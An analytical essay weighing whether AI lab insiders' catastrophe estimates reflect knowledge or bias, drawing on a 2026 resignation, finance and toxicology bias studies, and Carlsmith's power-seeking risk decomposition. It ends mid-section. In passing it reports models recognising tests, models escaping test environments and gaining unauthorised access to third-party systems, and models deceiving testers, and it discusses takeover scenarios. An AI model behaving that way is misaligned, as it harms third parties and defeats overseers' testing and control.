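# Do frontier AI lab insiders' views on catastrophic risk reflect superior knowledge or bias?

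## The dispute over how far to trust the people who build AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the most capable in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Many people who work at these labs think their technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and some put a number on it. Many people outside the labs find those numbers hard to believe. In this dispute, an insider is a current or recent employee or executive with access to things the lab has not published, and an outsider is anyone judging AI risk without that access, including academics, forecasters, officials and independent evaluators. Lab staff may know more, since they use new models before anyone else and know how the company made them. They also hold company stock and work among colleagues who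 mostly agree with them, and their employers gain or lose from what the public believes, so their views may lean towards alarm or reassurance for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that neither company is acting responsibly and that both are racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work and then does the research that produces its own successors. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out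 humanity before the decade is over, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff have not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff have but race anyway because they trust nobody else to get there first.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He called the risk from existing models low and, as GDN Online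 noted, did not describe how a future system would kill everyone.

These claims differ, though much of the coverage treated them as the same. Coxon reported what other people think *could* happen by about 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability that all humans will die by 2036, which is a narrower outcome than most people mean by "catastrophe". A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years and wrote that concern increases with employees' seniority, but he also gave no probability.

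The exchange is fairly strong evidence of what lab staff believe. Coxon described his colleagues' views, and colleagues still at the lab publicly confirmed his description. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know that a plan is missing, and admitting it does not obviously benefit his employer.

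They showed almost no evidence on the chance of extinction. Coxon published no documents, test results or internal messages. Forlini (2026) criticised him for this in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quoting Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who observed that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company. The closest thing to first-hand evidence Coxon gave was his statement in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models recognise when someone is testing them and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what competitive pressure would lead to later.

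The most concrete evidence in the exchange came from Marks, who pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems. Outsiders could already read about these incidents because the labs had disclosed them. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic's own assessment of 9 September describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to third-party systems during security tests.

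The thread's reach adds nothing to this. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg connects the difference to public anger about data centres and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible, whether or not it is true, because people keep hearing it.

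### From training run to release

Whether insiders know more than outsiders depends partly on how far along a model is in development. A lab first pretrains the model, which takes months and enormous computing power. Staff then post-train it, using examples, human ratings and automatically scored tasks to teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Other staff test it for dangerous abilities. During this period, employees may already be using the model for their own coding and research. The company releases the model only after this work, often with extra safeguards, and some models are never released.

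The gap between training a model and releasing it can be long. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 Redwood Research essay by Buck Shlegeris. In September 2026, Nolan reported, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Outsiders therefore knew about the training run, but only people inside OpenAI could watch how it was turning out.

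An employee may see early test scores, records of a model misbehaving, the training recipe, and how much staff time and computing power actually go to safety. An employee also hears what managers say in private, which Coxon drew on most. But no employee sees everything. A pretraining researcher can know a lot about why one model learns faster than another but little about the alignment team's latest results, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

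Outsiders such as governments and independent testers sometimes receive a model before the public does, but the lab decides when. In the same week as the resignation, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such systems. Anthropic declined to comment, according to GDN Online.

### What insiders might know, and how they might be biased

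The claim that lab insiders know more can mean two things. They may have private information, which is unpublished facts such as an unreleased model's score on a hacking test. They may also have tacit judgement, a skill that comes from doing the work and that they cannot fully put into words. For example, an engineer who has watched dozens of training runs may sense that a surprising result comes from a flaw in the test well before being able to say why.

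The distinction matters because outsiders have to check private information and tacit judgement differently. A lab can share private information, such as a test score, by publishing it. It can't share tacit judgement that way, so outsiders have to ask whether people with that experience have been right about similar questions before. Coxon's remark about models recognising tests is information, and other people can run the experiment. Hubinger's 10% must be mostly judgement, because no internal log contains that number and two people could read the same logs and arrive at 2% and 40%.

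Bias also takes more than one form. A speaker makes a strategic statement for its effect, whether or not they believe it. A sincere but biased belief is one the speaker holds more because of money, loyalty, selection or the company they keep than because of the evidence. Critics of the September posts suggested both. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock market listings. She also wondered why anyone would want to say such a thing, and said she would plead with investors to stay away. Her reaction points to a real problem for the marketing theory, because Anthropic was weeks from a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* found observers split over whether Hubinger's post was fear marketing or a communications blunder. An employer's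 interest does not explain much about a statement when people cannot agree whether the statement helps or hurts the employer.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the researchers mean what they say. He guesses that their belief in catastrophic risk comes from an ideology of technological salvation common in Silicon Valley, whose adherents expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it. He also argues that the recent break-ins involved one kind of system, a language model connected to a program that carries out whatever the model suggests, with hacking tools supplied, guardrails removed and nobody supervising for days at a time. Newport thinks such systems can do great harm but cannot become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too patchy. His point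 about the kind of system is useful because it ties the danger to choices the labs are making. His point about patchiness is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, given how fast the models have improved at working alone and at hacking. His explanation of why the researchers hold their belief, even if correct, doesn't settle whether they are right.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, and told Axios he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation is therefore a statement against interest, meaning one that goes against the interests of the speaker or the speaker's employer, though it is an imperfect example because he still holds OpenAI stock. A person who gives up that much money is probably sincere. But people also make sacrifices for false beliefs, so the forfeited stock is little evidence of whether Coxon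 absorbed his fears from the people around him. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. This suggests planning, but anyone who wants a warning heard might arrange that, whether or not they are sincere.

### Three positions on deference

The case for deferring to insiders is that the danger depends on what the next models can do, and lab staff find that out first, so their alarm is based on evidence everyone else will see later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AI might match people across most mental work. He wrote that only a few hundred people grasped what was coming, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs", as recounted by Fortune (2025). Axios applied the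 same reasoning to the September warnings, arguing that because these people see unreleased models, "it seems reckless not to take them seriously", but conceded that the warnings were impossible to validate.

Aschenbrenner's own case gives mixed support for deferring to insiders. He went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund named after the essay, which gives him a stake in its thesis, although he acquired that stake after writing it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later reviewed the essay's dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach also judged that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems had weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. If Dubach is right, Aschenbrenner's time inside a lab helped most with the questions closest to engineering.

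For years, people mainly used the argument from inside knowledge to defend reassurance, saying that the engineers understood these systems, the critics did not, and the engineers were calm. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. If he is right, some of that calm was strategic. The same argument now also supports alarmed insiders such as Hubinger and the more than 1,100 lab employees who signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Anyone who accepted the argument when insiders were calm but rejects it now has to explain why. Likewise, a reader who discounts Hubinger's views because Anthropic is about to sell shares should discount the company's official praise of its own safeguards that week at least as much.

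The best-known case against deferring to insiders predates this wave of alarm. In late 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had been promising steady gains from training ever larger models, but within weeks many were promoting a different method, which lets a model compute for longer before it answers. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor took this reversal as proof that insiders cannot reliably foresee AI progress, and urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to their predictions.

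They granted that insiders have private information, but argued that it puts them at most a few months ahead, because many companies are near the frontier and some publish their models outright. A few months matters little in a three-year forecast. They also argued that academia has as much AI expertise as industry, and that forecasts of AI progress are crude extrapolations that need little technical depth, since the deciding factors are often commercial or social. They called insiders' forecasting record poor, citing mainly a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars. They added that insiders have an obvious commercial motive. Ilya Sutskever, they pointed out, promoted scaling while OpenAI was using it to raise money, and played it down once he was running a start-up with far less to spend.

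On safety, Narayanan and colleagues argued that insiders had long hinted at alarming secrets, but that when whistleblowers finally came forward, they turned out to be speculating like everyone else. A footnote makes an exception for new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures. Coxon's thread fits this description well. It too was informative about how people inside the labs think and behave, but it added little on whether AI will kill anyone. Confidentiality agreements, however, make it harder to conclude that insiders have nothing more to reveal. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff wrote in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, as reported in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* An insider's warning may therefore be vague because the person has nothing to reveal or because they cannot legally reveal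 it.

Other parts of the 2024 argument have held up less well. The insiders were wrong about the method, or at least changed their minds about it, but they were right more broadly that models would keep getting much better. It is also doubtful that academics match the insiders' expertise where it matters most here, because no university trains frontier models, and academics have not had the chance to learn whatever can be learned only by training them. An executive's motive for predicting success while raising money is clear, but it is much harder to identify a motive in a researcher who quits and gives up unvested stock.

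A third view, between these two, is that insiders have a small edge that varies a great deal with the question. Shlegeris, who works outside the labs but talks often with their staff, roughly takes this view in the Redwood Research essay and puts the overall lead at about two and a half months. He treats early knowledge of what models can do as important but secondary. Some lab employees he knows moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after learning how their company trains its models and handles alignment problems, while others at frontier labs told him the confidential material didn't change their views that much. Since people who have seen this material disagree about how much it matters, outsiders have no reason to assume that it settles the question. A lead of two or three months also covers more developments when progress speeds up.

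On this view, an outsider should take Hubinger's word on whether Anthropic has a plan but be more careful with his 10% estimate. Estimates of about this size were circulating years before the models he works with existed. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's claim is stronger, since he was counting only extinction and only the next ten years, but the number alone cannot show that he has seen something others have not.

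## Writing down what knowledge and bias each predict

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% would make sense if he had seen worrying results inside Anthropic, but it would make just as much sense if he had spent years among people who already believed it. Most insiders' statements can be explained in both ways. A critic can attribute a stock-holding employee's alarm to marketing and the same employee's calm to protecting the company's sales, while someone who trusts insiders can attribute either to what the employee has seen. An explanation that fits anything an insider might say gains no support from what the insider does say, so it helps to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the evidence.

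The knowledge explanation is that insiders' views on risk differ from outsiders' because insiders have better evidence or more skill. The bias explanation is that the difference comes from interests, selection, group pressure or publicity. The two explanations make different predictions about six things that outsiders can at least partly check.

| What to check | Knowledge explanation predicts | Bias explanation predicts | Fits both, so decides nothing |
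|---|---|---|---|
| Later accuracy | Insiders' dated predictions turn out better than outsiders' predictions from the same time | Insiders' predictions turn out no better, or turn out worse where their employer has most at stake | Insiders correctly predict their own lab's release dates |
| Direction of error | Misses fall on both sides | Misses lean one way, towards alarm or towards reassurance | Two or three misses in the same direction |
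| Agreement between labs | Staff at labs with similar models and test results hold similar views | Views follow each lab's business position or culture, even where the models are similar | Staff at every lab agree with each other and disagree with outsiders |
| Differences by rank | Views follow access to relevant results, whatever the person's title or stock | Views follow stock, or the duty to speak for the company | Senior staff differ more from outsiders than junior staff do |
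| Change after leaving a lab | The view outlasts the job and changes only with new evidence | The view shifts once pay and colleagues no longer influence it | The view outlasts the job in someone who held it before joining |
| Outsiders see the evidence | Outsiders move towards the insiders' view | Outsiders stay where they were | Outsiders whom the lab picked, or who already agreed, endorse the view |

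Much of what people cite in this dispute belongs in the last column, including Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority at Anthropic. Senior staff probably see more internal results, but they probably also own more stock and have spent longer among like-minded colleagues. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find people with a lot of access to internal results and little stock, or the reverse. Evidence of sincerity also belongs in that column. Coxon's forfeited stock suggests that he is sincere, but a sincere belief can come from either knowledge or bias.

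If pay was distorting a person's view of AI risk, the view should change after they resign and the pay stops. Continued worry after a resignation therefore rules out that kind of bias, but not others. For example, people who already feared AI may have been more likely to take a job in AI safety, and they would still fear it after resigning, even if they had seen no inside evidence of danger.

Both explanations can also be true of the same person, since an insider may have real information and exaggerate it. Outsiders can usually measure only the net result, which is whether insiders' statements are a better guide than outsiders' statements, including any distortions in both.

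### Stock analysts with a client to please

Researchers in finance have run this kind of test on investment bank analysts, insiders whose position resembles that of lab staff. When a company first sells shares to the public, it hires an investment bank, called the underwriter, to price and sell them. The bank inspects the company closely beforehand, so its analysts may learn things that other banks' analysts don't. But the bank also wants the company's next deal. Analysts who helped bring in deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't, and an internal Morgan Stanley memo from the period set out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments" about clients.

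*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) set out what superior information and conflict of interest would each predict about underwriters' analysts. If these analysts had superior information, their "buy" recommendations should raise share prices more than those of unaffiliated analysts, and the shares should do better afterwards. If a conflict of interest dominated, they would tend to recommend shares that had been falling and needed a boost, investors would partly discount the advice, and the shares would do worse afterwards.

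They searched a database of brokers' daily comments for advice on 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 buy recommendations within a year of the companies going public, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. For each recommendation, they calculated the share's return minus the return on an index of companies of similar size.

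| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Three months on | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| One year on | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The gap in the three-day returns could be due to chance. The gaps before the recommendation, after three months and after a year are statistically significant, and all three support the conflict-of-interest explanation.

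In the best part of the study, Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters simply employed worse analysts. At 12 of the 14 large banks they examined, the shares the bank recommended did better when another bank had been the underwriter, so the same firms gave better advice when they had less at stake. After allowing for company size and industry, they also found that shares recommended by an independent analyst returned about 30 percentage points more than average in the two years after the company went public, while a recommendation from the company's own underwriter made no detectable difference.

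The returns cannot show whether the analysts knowingly slanted their advice. A bank may win a client because it honestly values the company more highly than its rivals do, and its analysts may then stick to that first opinion. Michaely and Womack sent their findings to 31 finance professionals and asked them whether this honest mistake or deliberate bias was the better explanation. Of the 26 who answered, 23 chose deliberate bias, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. These answers are only opinions, although the bankers' answers reflected badly on their own industry. An investor deciding whether to buy had little need to know which explanation was right, because the shares did equally badly either way.

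*Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicted analysts' favourable research was a believable signal of good inside news, which companies could not easily announce themselves because of legal liability. That is hard to reconcile with how badly the underwriters' picks did over the following year, but a source with a conflict of interest can still have useful information.

Michaely and Womack had hundreds of cases, each with a known outcome within a year or two, and they knew in advance which way the banks' interests would bias recommendations. Nobody studying AI risk has these advantages, and there is no record of outcomes for human extinction. The method applies best to insiders' short-range predictions about the next models. Outsiders could also adapt the study's comparison of each bank with itself by asking whether a lab's staff judge their own company's models more kindly, or more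 harshly, than a rival's.

### Experts on danger and who pays them

Studies of chemical and nuclear risk are closer in subject, because they asked experts how dangerous something was. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), summarised in *Intuitive Toxicology* by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, put the same questions to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government did. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) also found that toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, as well as with their gender and general outlook on the world. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that industry toxicologists viewed chemicals more favourably than academic toxicologists did.

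This difference alone fits both explanations. People in industry may play down risks, or they may know more about the chemicals they handle every day. The American survey also found that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues that animal tests predict effects on people, but less confident when the question specified that a test had shown a chemical to cause cancer. If they were biased, we would expect them to trust a method except when it gave unwelcome results. They could have good technical reasons to doubt that particular kind of result, so the finding doesn't prove bias, but only the knowledge explanation needs that extra assumption.

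*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers, which could reflect what each group knows. But separately from field, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Federal organisations aren't selling anything, so profit probably doesn't explain all of this difference. People may choose employers whose outlook they share, or adopt that outlook from colleagues after they arrive.

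None of these surveys could show who was right. Drug trials are a partial improvement, because many trials with different funding address similar questions about similar products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They could use only four papers on harms, too few to conclude much.

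Companies might get better results because they pay to test better drugs, but that cannot easily explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. The two groups looked alike on most standard quality checks, and the industry studies were better at hiding from participants and staff who was getting which treatment, so the bias was not visible as sloppy work.

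*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) explains how a well-run trial can still mislead. The drug company chooses the comparison drug, the doses, the length of the trial and whom to recruit. It often drafts the article as well, and trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal. A frontier lab similarly chooses which dangerous abilities to test for and which results to publish, so a careful safety test can be accurate and still give a lopsided picture.

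In the drug and chemical studies, any bias favoured the product. Those studies are good precedents for suspecting a lab that says its model is safe, but much weaker ones for suspecting a lab that says its technology could kill everyone, because none of them looked at an industry that might gain by frightening people.

### Interests on both sides

Money arguably favours reassurance, because customers and investors prefer safe products, and a company that admits to a danger invites regulation and lawsuits. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applies this argument to individual researchers, whose salaries, stock options, reputations and future jobs depend on AI development continuing unhindered. They may fear that one concession will lead to slower work, a moratorium or a ban. He compares them with tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless, and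 with oil companies that rejected concerns about climate change despite knowing better.

Others argue that AI companies profit from alarm. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes that investors who have put vast sums into AI need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He adds that such a technology could surely handle routine office tasks too. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues from the left that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment, and that the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. A reputation for taking the danger seriously may also help a lab recruit researchers who worry about it.

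Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real and says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That makes his claim more plausible but less useful for judging insiders, because if sincere and calculated warnings both count as sales pitches, we can't use the label to tell what a speaker believes or has seen. If the warnings were instead a deliberate marketing plan, as a cruder version of the claim holds, they should flatter the company and stop when the speaker leaves. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence doesn't fit the first prediction very well, and Coxon's resignation, as a statement against interest, doesn't fit the second.

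The timing of a lab's warnings is less useful than it seems for telling knowledge from bias. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public, all within a fortnight. A company would behave this way if it were cynical, or if it believed its warnings but expected its rivals to carry on regardless.

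The second charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Strict rules can benefit a large company if they cost its smaller rivals more. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has pressed this charge hardest. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he described the September alarm as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Supporters of regulation also make this charge. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

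Sacks also proposed what amounts to a test. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that if the labs are so worried, they should slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He would rely on companies' liability for harm their products cause rather than on government approval. A lab that slowed down alone, at great commercial cost, would give good evidence that it meant what it said. But refusing wouldn't show much, because a lab that sincerely thinks less careful rivals would overtake it will want rules that bind everyone, and so will a lab seeking regulatory capture.

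The content of the proposed rules is more informative than the request for them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei wants the rules to cover all frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, and that the proposal has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Rules that covered only frontier companies would largely spare the small firms that regulatory capture is supposed to hurt. They could still help Anthropic against its large rivals if Anthropic already does most of what the rules require.

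### What the replies prove

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers both charges. He points first to people with no company to promote. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander also points to people who were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in stock. Some of Alexander's other examples are less clearly independent of the labs. Hinton was at Google until 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom, but he rejoined the company as a board member in September 2026, Axios reported.

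Alexander's other main point is that the executives who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating with other people worried about superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. By 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was talking publicly about an arms race in which companies neglect safety. A financial interest in Anthropic cannot have caused a belief that Amodei held years before the company existed.

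This is a strong reply to the charge that the alarm is a corporate invention. It supports the knowledge explanation much less, and in one respect weakens it. If Amodei held roughly this view in 2013, he didn't get it from the results of unreleased models. If academics worry about as much as lab staff do, seeing those results may not have changed lab staff's minds much. Alexander's evidence best fits the explanation that a general argument about superintelligence persuaded many people both inside and outside the labs. That argument may be correct, but outsiders can assess it without deferring to people who have inside access. Private information could still have raised insiders' estimates of the risk or led them to expect superintelligence sooner, and Alexander's examples don't measure that.

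Critics can also share a lab's alarm about AI and still accuse the lab of profiting from that alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risk, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing a statement against Anthropic's forthcoming share sale. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) attacks the company for advertising its "safety" while racing to build self-improving AI. The signatories' complaint about Anthropic's conduct would be much weaker if the danger were imaginary.

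### Why a motive doesn't show an error

Someone with a motive to make a claim may make it whether or not it is true, so their making it is weaker evidence that it is true. If the motive is strong enough, it may be hardly any evidence at all, but it doesn't become evidence that the claim is false. A reader who fully discounts Hubinger's 10% should return to the estimate they would have had without it, which could be 1% or 30%.

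The stock analysts' record shows how large the mistake can be. Of the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended, 41% beat companies of similar size over the following year, compared with 51% of those that other analysts recommended. An investor who assumed that every share recommended by an underwriter's analyst would fail to beat similar companies would have been wrong about four times in ten.

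A motive may not predict whether a source's measurements will be higher or lower than other people's. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 for the others), though that difference could be due to chance. Yet the studies without industry sponsorship measured larger benefits. Adjusting the industry's measurements downwards because of its motive would have moved them further from the other studies' measurements.

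This is harder still with AI because people can't agree on what the motive favours, as the reactions to Hubinger's post showed. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported that the two companies were taking opposite public positions on employment. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said there was a real possibility that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the entry-level office jobs he had expected to disappear by then. Yet both companies sell similar products to similar customers, and both were about to file to sell shares. The same problem arises with extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes. A financial stake can't be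 enough to show that someone is wrong, because Amodei and LeCun both have one and disagree about whether there is anything to worry about.

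## Splitting a catastrophe estimate into the parts inside knowledge can inform

A single figure such as Hubinger's 10% combines things lab employees can learn from their work with things they know no better than anyone else. Breaking the figure into steps separates them. For example, if a lab has a 50% chance of building a dangerous system, and such a system would have a 20% chance of escaping control, multiplying the two gives a 10% chance that both happen. Inside knowledge might change one of those numbers a lot and the other hardly at all.

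The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation outside the labs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems take power from humanity in ways nobody intended. It leaves out disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI. The table shows Carlsmith's published estimates from April 2021, followed by figures for an imaginary lab employee who has seen a very capable unreleased model and watched several attempts to correct its behaviour fail.

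| Step, assuming the earlier steps have happened | Carlsmith | Imaginary employee | What lab staff can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: people can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 95% | A lot |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build it | 80% | 80% | A fair amount, mostly public |
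| Alignment: versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look worth using | 40% | 60% | A lot about today's models, less about later ones |
| Serious harm: some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | Something about their own company |
| Takeover: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 40% | Little |
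| Catastrophe: that loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 95% | Nothing special |
| All six | about 5% | about 11% | |

Carlsmith's total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1%. The employee's is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 11.3%. Alarming evidence on the two steps that lab staff know most about has roughly doubled the estimate. Raising both steps to 100% would bring it to only 20%. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's numbers and ends up at 50% must also have raised at least one of the other four probabilities.

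Inside evidence can also lower the estimate. If the employee had seen the same capable model but found it surprisingly easy to correct, they might put capability at 95% and alignment at 20%. The total would then be 3.8%, lower than Carlsmith's.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps, so its closeness to 11% is a coincidence. Carlsmith was still outside the labs, which shows that a person can double their estimate without private information. Doubling is also a small change compared with the range of Carlsmith's estimates. Using low and high figures for each step gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith wrote that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood.

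### What a lab employee can know

Lab staff know most about capability. They can use an unreleased model and see whether it follows a plan for days or loses track after an hour. Knowing how the company trained it also helps them guess how much the next one will improve. Carlsmith had to rely mainly on trends and other people's forecasts. Much of the staff's advantage disappears when the company releases the model. By late 2026, an outsider using public systems could see a good deal of the evidence for the 95% estimate.

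The same goes for incentives. Employees know what customers pay for and what managers have asked teams to build, but anyone can see that the labs sell systems that plan and act. Carlsmith's main doubt in 2021 was whether businesses would want such systems or would use collections of specialised tools instead.

Employees can see a model deceive its testers, what the company did about it, and whether the behaviour came back. This is good evidence about the alignment of models that people can still correct, but Carlsmith's alignment step concerns much stronger models, on which today's fixes may not work. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless the models were actively and successfully deceiving people. Coxon's remark that models now recognise tests weakens that expectation. It could reasonably raise the estimate from 40% towards 60%, but not to 95%,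 because a model can recognise a test without using that knowledge to hide anything.

Serious harm depends less on any one lab. An Anthropic employee knows about Anthropic's safeguards and near misses, but a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, could start with a rival lab, a careless customer or an army. Few lab researchers know how armed forces will use these systems or how much officers will let the systems control.

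Whether an AI takeover succeeds depends on how the rest of the world reacts. To prevent it, governments would have to notice the danger and agree on a response, while hospitals, banks and power grids kept working. Training a model teaches a person almost nothing about how likely that is. For example, nobody could have predicted from a training log that the US government would order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as it did on 12 June 2026. Executives who meet officials regularly may know more than researchers do about how governments would react, but the officials also have that knowledge.

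The last step is mostly a value judgement, and Carlsmith admits he hasn't thought about it much. He also counts some outcomes in which nobody dies as catastrophes, so his estimate isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's, which is the chance that everyone dies. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is evidence about the alignment step, but his 10% also depends on the later steps, where his job helps him much less.

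### How far capability alone should move an estimate

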